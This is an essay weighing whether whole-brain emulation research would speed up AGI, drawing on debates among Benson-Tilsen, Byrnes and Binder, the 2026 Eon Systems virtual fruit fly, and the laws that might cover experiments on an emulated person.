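Binder's timetable supports Benson-Tilsen. Even with superintelligent help, Binder expects the mouse tests and the human scan to take four to eight months after researchers have worked out the learning rules. Somebody would therefore know those rules for at least that long before the first emulated person could help anyone. Without superintelligent help, the gap could last years.

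Benson-Tilsen also doubts that a mind has to be humane to be useful. A project might emulate enough of the brain to produce something that learns and solves problems but lacks some of what makes people care about one another. If the project then ran out of money, it would leave that system behind.

### Training the missing parts

Researchers might not have to measure everything, because they could train a model to estimate the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning how structure relates to function in small animals, then using that relationship to estimate the missing values in larger brains. Benson-Tilsen also points to two 2024 models of the fruit fly whose makers set some values by training the model to perform a task or match behaviour.

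He thinks an emulation becomes less human the more its builders rely on this. Suppose a project knows how neurons respond from moment to moment but not how synapses change overnight. It could train an artificial learning rule until the emulation does well on memory tests. Many rules might pass, but few would change the person as their own brain would have. The emulation might match the original for 30 seconds and then become less and less like them as it learned. Usefulness is much easier to score than whether a mind is still the same person, so the training would mostly make the emulation more useful. The project would also have shown AI companies how to turn pieces of a human brain into a more capable machine.

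This argument is convincing when a model is trained to match the performance of the whole mind, but less so when it is trained to match a measurement of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work on mouse cortex showing that a synapse's size predicts its strength. A model trained on such data becomes more like a brain as it improves. Benson-Tilsen answers that an emulation needs more than synaptic strength, and that the slower changes are much harder to measure. He is wrong, though, to say that the survey doesn't seem to require plasticity in a minimal emulation.

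### Copying without understanding

A project could try to avoid partial emulations by copying a brain without learning anything general about brains. If the copy failed, the project would disband and publish nothing. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this is coherent. With a machine that recorded every atom in a brain and a computer that could simulate them all, someone could copy the brain without understanding how it works.

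Nobody has such machines. Byrnes points out that the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it has to simulate every transistor. Practical proposals save effort by moving away from pure copying. They involve modeling neurons instead of atoms, testing the model on a small piece of tissue and training whatever is missing.

Even a successful copy-only project would leave dangerous tools behind. Anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a small chunk of cortex, make many copies of it and train the result. Benson-Tilsen expects the methods to spread as staff change jobs. He also expects "stimulus diffusion", in which merely learning that something works prompts other people to try it.

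A project could instead leave out the learning rules, as Dalrymple's plan probably would. Benson-Tilsen thinks the result would be about as useful as a language model, which we already have. One commenter imagined a hierarchy of many short-lived copies, each doing a few seconds of work. Benson-Tilsen asked whether anyone was even 20 percent confident that emulated humans who each run for 30 seconds, arranged this way, could save the world within five years. He said the answer might decide whether he considers connectome-based emulation research harmful.

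### A project that leaks nothing

The other option is for one large, well-funded project to do all the work in secret. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this wouldn't speed up AI if nothing leaked, but he finds it implausible that such a large, long project could stay secret. Binder estimates that building the microscopes and processing the tissue for a one-year human scan would take 1,500 to 4,000 people at its peak. The field is so small that others in it would notice if a hundred people stopped publishing.

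But most of the staff wouldn't need to know the dangerous part. Suppose that everyone who knows the learning rules has a one in 10,000 chance per year of leaking them (an invented number). If n people know the rules for t years, the secret survives with a probability of about

e^(−nt/10,000).

The chance of keeping the project secret is only 14 percent with 2,000 people over ten years, but 97 percent with 100 people over three years. The second figure is too high because the calculation leaves out hackers, who might need to break in only once. Still, a small group that worked out the rules late and finished quickly might have a reasonable chance.

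Scanning the brain first would therefore help. But if the project had guessed wrong about which molecules to record, it would have to scan again while already keeping its most important secret.

Researchers in a sealed project would also have to resist using their own discoveries to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen has little faith in letting good people do dangerous research. In his view, AI safety researchers who worked openly on the ideas behind AGI sped up AI without learning how to make it safe, and those who avoided such ideas didn't learn how either. He expects emulation researchers to face the same dilemma.

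Benson-Tilsen allows that a secret emulation project might work if a company had already discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into AGI. The project would then have much less left to reveal. It would need a human connectome and some remaining details, and might finish fast enough to stay secret. He also allows that emulating the brain's electrical activity alone might be easy and useful after all, that mapping connections might be harmless, and that AI developers might find partial emulations harder to exploit than he expects. He says he is nowhere near an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

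### Flourish

Benson-Tilsen names Flourish as a company that would eagerly adopt any better way to extract the brain's methods. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, confirms that the company exists and reports that the round values it at $2.5 billion. Citing Wired, she writes that about a fifth of the money came from Bezos. The other investors include Alphabet's venture arm GV, Lux Capital and the healthcare fund Catalio. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded the company in 2025. Reardon earlier co-founded CTRL-Labs, whose technology is used in Meta's gesture-reading wristband.

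Flourish wants to build AI that uses much less electricity than large language models. It says a server graphics card uses about 30 times more energy than the brain to process information, and it hopes to cut this by more than a factor of ten. Deutscher describes plans for an in-house neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, groups of neurons that may play a key role in processing information. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it plans to release a continuously learning model for consumer devices. According to the French report *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, the company's neuroscientists and AI researchers are running biological experiments to find the fundamental algorithm of thought.

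So Benson-Tilsen is right that a well-funded company wants this knowledge. Binder puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so Flourish raised more than a decade's worth in one round. A company that wants continuous learning would be especially interested in the rules of plasticity. But an investment isn't evidence that the brain's methods will work well on chips, and Flourish may find those methods without help from emulation researchers. Benson-Tilsen replies that a determined emulation project might still discover something Flourish would have missed.

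### Byrnes's defence of connectomics

Byrnes agrees with the main argument as it applies to projects that aim at a full human emulation, but he objects to treating all the steps towards one alike. He would rather ask what a particular project would reveal. He still thinks, as in 2023, that a connectome would reveal much more about human drives than about intelligence.

His reason is that the cortex seems to run one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which researchers can study in a small sample. They have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, along with the detailed map of a cubic millimetre. He doubts that a map of the whole brain would add much to what a small laboratory had already measured about a cortical column.

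By contrast, Byrnes describes the circuits behind innate drives as a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers carefully describe about ten groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years at that rate. A connectome wouldn't replace these studies, but it could help researchers choose which groups to study first. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome by around 2040, or 2050 if money is short. He also helped with an essay supporting such work from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and says a White House document on funding priorities cited the essay.

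Benson-Tilsen isn't sure that connectomics alone would be harmful, since he doesn't think it could produce an emulation. But he suspects that the human cortex may differ enough from the mouse's to give AI developers new ideas, and he thinks that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. He is also wary of anyone who offers a lot more safety in return for slightly faster AI. He compares judging these offers to shopping at a used-car lot where some cars are good but the buyer can't tell which. He says funders have misjudged such offers before, so they should spend their money on something else.

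Byrnes calls this an overreaction, because he thinks people should still judge the next argument on its merits, despite past mistakes. He adds that nobody needs to understand kindness to build AGI, so the work may never happen unless someone does it deliberately. Benson-Tilsen replies that he wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause on AGI to 28 years for an extra 0.1 percent chance of learning within ten years how to give AI good goals. He admits that these might be straw numbers. Byrnes probably wouldn't accept them as a description of his project, since he thinks AI developers would learn very little from the map that they couldn't already learn without it.

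### Treaties, norms and stigma

The two also disagree about how long anyone could hold back the research. Benson-Tilsen thinks a treaty, professional and academic norms, public opinion and social stigma could together delay AGI quite significantly, though not forever. He accepts that nobody can stop people from thinking about how intelligence works, but thinks they could become afraid to discuss their ideas or feel guilty about sharing them.

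Byrnes considers this extremely unlikely, partly because governments have done little to restrict basic research in other dangerous fields. He also thinks researchers would get around the stigma without meaning to. Most of the people he knows of who are designing successors to language models already describe their work in terms that sound like safety, and he believes they are generally sincere. He mentions one researcher who went through an AI safety training programme and then returned to the same kind of work for a higher salary at a nonprofit that says it focuses on safety.

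Emulation may be easier to discourage than AI theory, because a theorist needs only a small computer, while an emulation project needs human brains, thousands of microscopes and specialists who mostly know one another. But colleagues' disapproval would probably matter most to academics who publish and want to keep their reputations. It might do little to stop a private company with its own laboratory and $500 million.

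### AI without the brain, and animals before people

One commenter considers the danger mostly irrelevant, because AI companies have no trouble improving their systems without neuroscience. Unless governments ban AGI research, he expects those companies to build superintelligence anyway. If governments do ban it, he thinks funding emulation would be the safest next step.

Benson-Tilsen answered that people want emulations because an emulated person could do something that existing AI can't. But researchers would have to put that ability into a computer in some form before the emulated person exists, and AI developers could then take it. If existing AI already has the ability, what researchers learn from the brain is less dangerous, but the emulation is also less useful. He also thinks emulation research would undermine a ban, because it is itself a form of AGI research.

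This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that emulated people will outthink AI, but a weaker one to those who mainly want people they can trust. An emulated person no cleverer than the best AI might still be valuable for checking its work, and the project that produced them might have given AI developers little they didn't already have. Binder raises the separate objection of doubting that early emulations would be trustworthy enough for this.

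The same commenter would move from fruit flies to mice and then small primates before attempting a human. Ordinary scientists could test each emulation against real animals, whereas nobody has a comparable test for whether a new kind of AI is safe. He didn't believe that an emulated mouse would turn into a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran.

Benson-Tilsen worries that if researchers emulated a mouse brain, somebody else would multiply its cortex many times over and train the result. A commenter replied that knowing every neuron might not help much, since developers can read every number inside a language model and still don't understand how it thinks. But developers enlarge and retrain language models without that understanding, and they might do the same to a mouse emulation.

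Animal emulations would also be cheap enough for many groups to try this. If computing needs scale with the number of neurons, and a human emulation needs 20,000 chips, as Binder estimates, a mouse would need about 16, costing roughly $33 an hour. A company could run 1,000 variants for about $33,000 an hour, less than Binder's central price for running one person. The stepwise plan is a good way to find mistakes in an emulation, but each success gives a larger group of people something they can afford to modify, so the project would have to keep its mouse emulation secret too.

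### Binder's estimate of a day

Binder reaches a much less alarming conclusion about the effect on AI. He estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. He multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, which he puts at 3 percent, by the money's share of one year's spending on relevant neuroscience, which he puts at 7 percent:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

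His low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. He bases the 3 percent partly on history, finding that neuroscience contributed little to the major advances in machine learning, and almost nothing in the last five years. Temporal-difference learning, a method for learning from predicted rewards, is a famous but only apparent exception. Its inventor developed it from psychology and mathematics nearly a decade before researchers found that dopamine neurons fire in a similar way.

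Benson-Tilsen doesn't dispute this history. He thinks neuroscience has contributed little to AI because neuroscientists haven't yet got far enough, and he expects this to change as someone approaches a working emulation. Binder allows for such a breakthrough by supposing a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscientists discover something fundamental that speeds up AI by five years, an estimate he calls generous. The average speedup would then be one year per decade. He puts spending on relevant neuroscience at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, so $100 million would be 0.5 to 1 percent of a decade's spending and would account for two to four days of that speedup.

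This assumes every dollar of relevant neuroscience is equally likely to lead to the discovery. Benson-Tilsen thinks the danger is concentrated in projects that need the brain's learning rules, and Binder himself says almost nobody is working on those rules. If $100 million paid for half the work behind the breakthrough, its share would be six months.

They also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Binder expects it so soon that a discovery about the brain 15 years from now would probably come too late to matter. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, so the same discovery could still bring it much closer.

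Bringing AGI forward by even a day may matter compared with Binder's estimate of the benefit, a reduction of about three in a million in the risk of an existential catastrophe. Suppose that delaying AGI by a year would reduce that risk by one percentage point (an invented number). Bringing it forward by a day would then add about 27 in a million, nine times the benefit. The two effects would cancel out if a year's delay reduced the risk by about 0.11 percentage points. Binder already considers the investment a poor use of money, but anyone who thinks a year's delay would reduce the risk by more than that should conclude from his figures that the investment does more harm than good.

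## The emulated fruit fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes to emulate human brains, released a video of a simulated fruit fly. The fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae and then eats, while dots representing neurons flicker beside it. On 8 March, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Most of the specialists who have commented disagree, and the company's technical account, published two days later, is much more cautious than his post.

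### Three published models in a loop

According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the project combined models that other people had already published. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues at Berkeley built the brain model from a map of one female fly's brain and described it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). The map contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. The Berkeley researchers ran a version with 127,400 neurons, while Eon gives a figure of about 140,000, roughly the count in the finished map.

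Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule. Its voltage v changes at the rate

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,

where V_rest is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and resets. Each time it fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts per synapse to the g of every neuron it connects to, or subtracts that amount if it is inhibitory. With these numbers, about 160 excitatory synapses have to deliver a signal at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 is the only number that Shiu and colleagues adjusted themselves. They chose it so that a strong sugar signal would make MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

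The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that another group based on an X-ray scan. It came with walking controllers, programs that imitate how real flies walk, and Eon modified these only slightly. Every 15 milliseconds, Eon's software turns events in the virtual world into activity in the brain model's sensory neurons. For instance, sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The software then runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads a few output neurons and passes commands to the body. One type of neuron sets the forward speed, two types steer, another triggers grooming, and MN9 controls feeding.

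A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, counting the copies of each type, that carry such commands out of the brain. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that about 15,000 other neurons in the nerve cord turn the commands into leg movements. Eon simulated none of these nerve cord neurons. Instead, its staff chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. A third published model supplies the visual activity, which Eon calls somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the simulated fly does. Eon also lists hunger, hormones and learning among the largely missing features. Looming objects can activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the body doesn't yet flee.

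### What 91 and 95 percent measure

Andregg's posts cited "91% behavior accuracy". Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, complained that Eon's technical account never explained the figure, according to TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge. In an announcement reposted by General_Effort in *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claimed that the brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. Both figures match results in the 2024 paper, which came out before the model had a body.

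The 91 percent is the share of 164 testable predictions that agreed with experiments on living flies. A typical prediction was that a certain neuron would respond to sugar, or that silencing a certain neuron would make flies less likely to stick out their feeding tubes for water.

The 95 percent figure isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the paper's largest experiment. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in the model and in living flies, and checked whether the feeding tube lifted. The model predicted lifting for 11 types and was right about 10. It predicted no lifting for the other 95 and was right about 91. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 percent.

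This is less impressive than it sounds. Only 14 of the 106 types lifted the tube in living flies, so always guessing "no lifting" would have scored 87 percent. The model was right on 84 percent of the predictions outside this experiment. Neither of the model's accuracy figures measures how closely Eon's fly walks or searches for food like a real one.

The wiring does matter, though. With the real connection strengths, sugar signals made MN9 fire in every simulation. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations. A wiring diagram hasn't been enough to emulate the worm, but the fly results suggest that it can predict a good deal about quick reflexes.

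Some of the model's mistakes may come from biology it omits. An inhibitory neuron called Phantom makes living flies extend the feeding tube, perhaps by quieting a second inhibitory neuron that holds the feeding circuit back. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to quiet. The model also missed the importance of a neuron called Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene for processing peptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced, so Usnea may depend on chemical messengers that the model leaves out. Byrnes expects people who copy a brain without understanding it to miss this sort of chemistry.

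### Why specialists reject the word "upload"

Since the body's controllers supply the walking and grooming, a very poor emulation of the brain could still produce a convincing video. Preserving Hope points out that three rules would produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk. The Carboncopies Foundation calls this a "puppet effect" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, and wants developers to check whether the neurons in an emulation fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, even when the fly isn't performing a task.

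Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the same point with an experiment. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination to walk using deep reinforcement learning. The article says Eon used the same kind of training, but Eon describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon is right, the worm experiment isn't a direct test of its fly, but it still shows how little a walking body reveals about the brain attached to it. A better test would be to run Eon's fly with shuffled wiring. Judging by the 2024 results, the shuffled fly would rarely eat, so the brain model probably contributes something to the video, though the three rules could contribute the same thing.

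Kenneth Hayworth, a fly researcher who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, also called the video misleading. He thinks it will probably take years, possibly decades, to learn how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves, and that until then nobody can truthfully claim to have uploaded one. His criticism is more credible because he wants uploading to succeed.

Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg stands by his claim and says there are different levels of uploading. But by that definition, as Preserving Hope notes, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon used it. Eon's fly also lacks plasticity, so it doesn't meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requirements for an emulation. It is still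 useful engineering, and according to Preserving Hope, nobody in the field would have objected to a more modest description.

### From publication to copying

The case is better evidence about how quickly published work spreads. The brain map and the brain model appeared in October 2024, and the improved body followed late that year. Early in 2025, Eon approached Brunton and a colleague about a collaboration that never happened. Eon showed a poster of its virtual fly at a conference later that year and released the video in March 2026. Combining the public parts therefore took at most about 17 months. Eon credits five people with the work, including Shiu, who knew the brain model better than anyone could from reading about it.

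Eon shared the code for the brain model but not, at first, the code that connects it to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Withholding that code probably didn't delay others for long. Brunton's team started its worm-driven fly in December 2025 and released a preprint within about four months. Brunton had also reviewed several grant applications for similar projects. Once all the other parts are public, keeping the last step secret may give a developer a lead of only a few months.

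The male fly map spread even faster. Google announced it on 3 September 2026, and by the following Monday programmers were demonstrating versions that played Doom and Super Mario 64, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports. The map's licence allows anyone to copy and change the data. Pinheiro's *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (2026) reports that one programmer put more than six million of the fly's connections into a Minecraft add-on. The compressed wiring takes up about 23 megabytes, so most people could download it in seconds. By contrast, correcting the first version of the earlier female map took 33 person-years.

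That last figure comes from Mineault (2026). *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* examined how the demonstrations worked and found that most made little use of the fly's brain. The one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single track and failed on others. Some programmers had trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, so the wiring itself hardly affected the result. Getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement is still a research problem. Hobbyists had the data within days but lacked the skill to use it. Secrecy might therefore protect know-how for longer than data, at least until a competitor hires the people with that know-how.

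A human emulation would also need thousands of specialized chips, whereas the 2024 fly model can run on an ordinary computer, taking about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate one second.

### Switching neurons on and off

Shiu and colleagues activate a neuron in the model by sending it randomly timed signals at a chosen average rate, and silence one by deleting all its outputs. In one experiment, they silenced each of 200 neurons in turn at eight strengths of sugar signal. They did 30 runs per setting, for a total of 48,000 runs of one simulated second each. At five minutes per run, a computer with 64 threads could finish in under three days.

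Similar tests on living flies take much more work. Researchers breed flies in which chosen neurons respond to light, fix the flies to a glass slide with nail polish and shine a laser at them. Neither the main text of the 2024 paper nor Eon's account mentions an ethics review for the living flies or the simulated ones. Animal research law generally doesn't cover insects.

Deleting a neuron's outputs is a standard method for studying brain models, but in an emulated person this modification would be a small brain injury. A taboo on modifying emulated people would therefore have to stop neuroscientists from using this method on the brain they would most want to study.

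Andregg told The Verge that he and his collaborators think their fly is "conscious in a limited sense". RoboHorizon's *EON Uploaded a Fruit Fly's Brain, and It Actually Works* (2026) reports that he also said nobody knows what its experience is, and that Eon is working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". Eon has described no safeguard other than its own good intentions. If Andregg means what he said, the company built the fly even though it thought the fly might have experiences.

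The hobbyists had even less reason to hold back. They made the virtual fly trade cryptocurrency, and someone supposedly made it bisexual. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists damaging and rewiring the network among the things developers can do with the map. Some people felt uneasy, and one Reddit user worried about torture. Mineault replies that these virtual brains aren't conscious. The unease doesn't seem to have stopped the experiments.

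This was a small-scale version of the free-for-all that Byrnes expects after publication. But it was a weak test of restraint, because few people believe that these models can suffer. Many of those who took part might stop if an emulated person begged them to.

### From a fly to a person

*The First whole-brain emulation* (Clark, 2026) quotes Wissner-Gross's argument that if a fly's brain can control a simulated body, emulating a mouse becomes a question "of scale, not of kind". Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years. A mouse has about 560 times as many neurons as the fly model, but scale isn't the only difference. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning. Eon's fly can't learn, because its connection strengths never change.

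It doesn't reproduce an individual fly either. The brain's wiring comes from one animal, the neurons' settings from experiments on other animals, and the body from a separate scan. The wiring may contain traces of something that the fly it came from learned, but Eon hasn't shown that its model remembers anything. Researchers therefore can't use it to find out whether a copy would keep the original's memories, or whether the copy's character would drift over months as Binder fears.

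There is also no sign that the fly has helped AI developers. Holod's *Ученый назвал возможным перенос человеческого сознания в симуляцию* (2026) credits Eon with a preprint in which a model based on the fly's brain learned faster than standard neural networks and controlled its body more accurately. Eon's model doesn't learn, so the preprint probably describes somebody else's work. Better control of a simulated fly is also a long way from better AI in general. The lack of any sign of help is only weak evidence against Benson-Tilsen's argument about partial emulations, because Eon's fly has no learning rules for AI developers to copy.

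## What present rules say about experiments on an emulated mind

Nobody needed permission to make a virtual fly play Doom. An imagined experiment shows how much protection an emulated person would have under present rules. Suppose a woman with a terminal illness volunteers for emulation. After she dies, technicians preserve her brain and scan it, which destroys it. A company runs the emulation, which talks, remembers and learns as she did. Two years later, the company's engineers want to double the number of neurons in her emulated cortex and let the new ones form their own connections, hoping to make her a better programmer.

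Several laws come close to covering experiments on emulated people, though legislators wrote none of them with such people in mind. No emulated person has ever existed, so no court has applied these laws to one, and any view of how they would apply is a guess based on their wording.

### Living individuals and live animals

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on research with human subjects. According to the version on the Social Security Administration's website, federal agencies apply it to research that they conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so a company that pays for its own experiments may fall outside it. If a federal grant funds the volunteer's emulation, whether the rule protects the emulation depends on whether it is a human subject. According to Stanford's *Human Subject* (2021), the regulation defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom an investigator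 obtains information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses or generates.

The volunteer clearly met this definition while researchers were interviewing her and recording her brain, but she stopped meeting it when she died. Her lawyer could argue that the emulation is also a living individual, since it remembers her life and objects to things as she would have. I doubt that would persuade many judges, because "living" is usually included in a definition to exclude people who have died.

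The rule might still protect her husband, though this reading is also untested. If the engineers read private facts about him from her emulated memories, they obtain identifiable private information about a living individual, which could make him a human subject. An ethics board would then have to consider his privacy, but not whether his emulated wife objects to having her cortex enlarged.

The EU's main law on animal experiments, Directive 2010/63, can't protect an emulated human, because it covers only live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses. It does matter for the mice that researchers would emulate first. It protects a laboratory mouse if a procedure may hurt it at least as much as a skilfully inserted needle would, and the protection lasts until someone kills, rehomes or releases the mouse. Since scanning a brain requires a dead mouse, the law would stop applying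 just before the emulation started.

The directive also gives laboratories a reason to switch to emulated animals. It aims partly to replace research animals with other methods, and Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* mentions suggestions that virtual animals could do this. A laboratory that moved all its painful experiments to emulated mice would be doing what the law encourages, and inspectors would probably have no authority over what it did to them. This would be a good outcome if emulated mice feel nothing, but possibly a terrible one if they do feel.

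### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is more promising, because it covers software. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with some autonomy. The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so even an emulation without plasticity could qualify.

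The volunteer's emulation easily fits most of the definition. The word "designed" is harder to apply, because evolution and her own life shaped her brain and the company only copied it. But engineers did design the program that runs the copy, and I suspect that would be enough. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) say that the definition should not be applied mechanically and that each system should be judged by its own characteristics. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

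If the emulated volunteer is an AI system under the Act, she is a product and the company is her provider. The Act is meant to protect people from AI systems, so a court would probably not use it to protect an AI system from its owner. One could still argue that harm to her counts, because the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity and doesn't specify who suffers the harm.

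The Act could still restrain the experiment to protect other people. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Nobody trains a scanned mind in the usual sense. Fitting its neuron models to recordings might count as training, but the volunteer's useful skills and knowledge came from 60 years of ordinary living, not from computer training.

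A regulator might instead count everything the emulation learns while it runs. Binder's simplest program for a human emulation performs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations for each second of simulated time, so it would reach the threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 710,000 seconds,

or about eight days. With his more efficient program, this would take somewhere between 12 weeks and 14 months. If someone reverse-engineered the brain and got its work done with 10¹⁵ operations a second, the estimate Binder takes from Carlsmith, the emulated mind would need 317 years. Since a reverse-engineered emulation is the kind Byrnes fears most, a compute threshold gets the danger the wrong way round.

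The Commission can also classify a model as risky on its own initiative, or after an alert from a scientific panel, however much computing power its training used. This is probably the most useful power in any of these laws, although someone would have to notice the emulation first. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The engineers could therefore enlarge the volunteer's cortex in their own laboratory, and these particular duties would begin only when the company sold the result. That could be too late if the mind is dangerous as soon as it runs.

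### State laws on AI personhood

Some US states have made it harder for an emulated person to gain rights. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, a survey posted on LessWrong, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI legal personhood, declare that it cannot be conscious, or both. Four of the bills have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved another by 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

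The four laws differ in ways that would matter to the volunteer. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* leaves AI out of the definition of "person" that applies across the state's statutes. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's law, unlike Idaho's and Utah's, doesn't forbid anyone to grant personhood.

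Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars every court, legislature and rule-making agency in the state from granting or recognizing the personhood of AI. The chapter doesn't define AI, but it defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The volunteer's lawyer might claim that her emulation is still a member, though a judge would probably answer that species are made of organisms. Tennessee's law leaves less room for argument because, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), it excludes AI, algorithms, hardware, machines of any type and any "software program" from the meaning of "person". The law took effect as a public chapter in April 2026, though The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending two months later.

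None of this seems to have been about emulated people. Liebman reports that Idaho's sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* traces the more recent bills to religious belief, worries that companies will blame their AI for harm, and concern for children who use chatbots. A legislator who wants to stop companies from blaming their AI may have no view on whether a dead person's emulation should be able to sue.

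The law could limit what the company does to the volunteer even while denying her personhood. A laboratory mouse has some legal protection without being a legal person, and Tennessee could ban the enlargement of emulated brains without changing its definition of a person. But she couldn't go to court in her own name or own the computers she runs on, and those are the ordinary ways a person stops someone else's experiment.

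She might get around this with a company. Liebman cites legal scholar Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" run by AI. Before her death, the volunteer could set up a corporation that owns her scan and agrees to follow the emulation's instructions. Engineers who altered her emulated cortex without permission would then be tampering with the corporation's property. This is a strange way to protect someone, and it depends on human directors keeping their word, but I see no obvious reason it would fail.

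### What public bodies have discussed

Official guidance on neuroscience has mostly dealt with living patients and with who uses the research. The EU came closer than any other public body to funding a human emulation with the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and whose early plans included simulating a whole human brain. EU funding rules limited the project to civil applications. In 2018, its ethics researchers published an opinion on dual-use research, which has both harmless and harmful applications. They thought the distinction between civil and military research was too simple, and considered political, security, intelligence and military uses together.

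The civil-use rule is sensible. It would have kept an army from commissioning work to enlarge a woman's cortex, but it wouldn't have stopped a company from doing so to get better software out of her, because that is a civil application.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It isn't binding and mainly covers devices that read or influence living nervous systems, with much attention to mental privacy, consent and children. Under the 2018 neuroethics principles for the US National Institutes of Health's brain research programme, scientists should watch for malign uses and for effects on a person's autonomy. China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for brain-computer interface research in 2024, which distinguish devices that restore a lost ability from those that enhance healthy people.

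None of these documents sets a rule for modifying an emulated human mind. The Chinese guidelines' distinction comes closest, since doubling a cortex is clearly enhancement, but those guidelines concern devices attached to people who have bodies. An ethics committee that wanted to stop the experiment could borrow arguments from all of the documents but could not cite a rule that covers it.

### Treating a copy like the original

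The proposals for restraint come from philosophers and people in the field. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) suggests a principle of analogy, under which an emulated animal is treated as one ought to treat the original, because it is uncertain whether the emulation has any moral status. An emulated mouse would then get the care that a real mouse should get.

Sandberg told Live Science that he once switched off his office computer, realized he was deleting a neural network, and wondered whether he had killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria under his shoes, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about. The principle handles this well because it requires very little when the original is very simple. It would have allowed everything Eon and the hobbyists did.

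A surgeon who wanted to graft extra brain tissue into a healthy woman so that she could write better code would need her consent and an ethics board's approval, and the board would almost certainly refuse. If an emulated volunteer deserves the same treatment, the same experiment on her would almost certainly be refused too. The EU's directive on animal experiments still applies when the animal is anaesthetised. By the same analogy, an engineer who promised to switch off the emulation's pain would still need approval.

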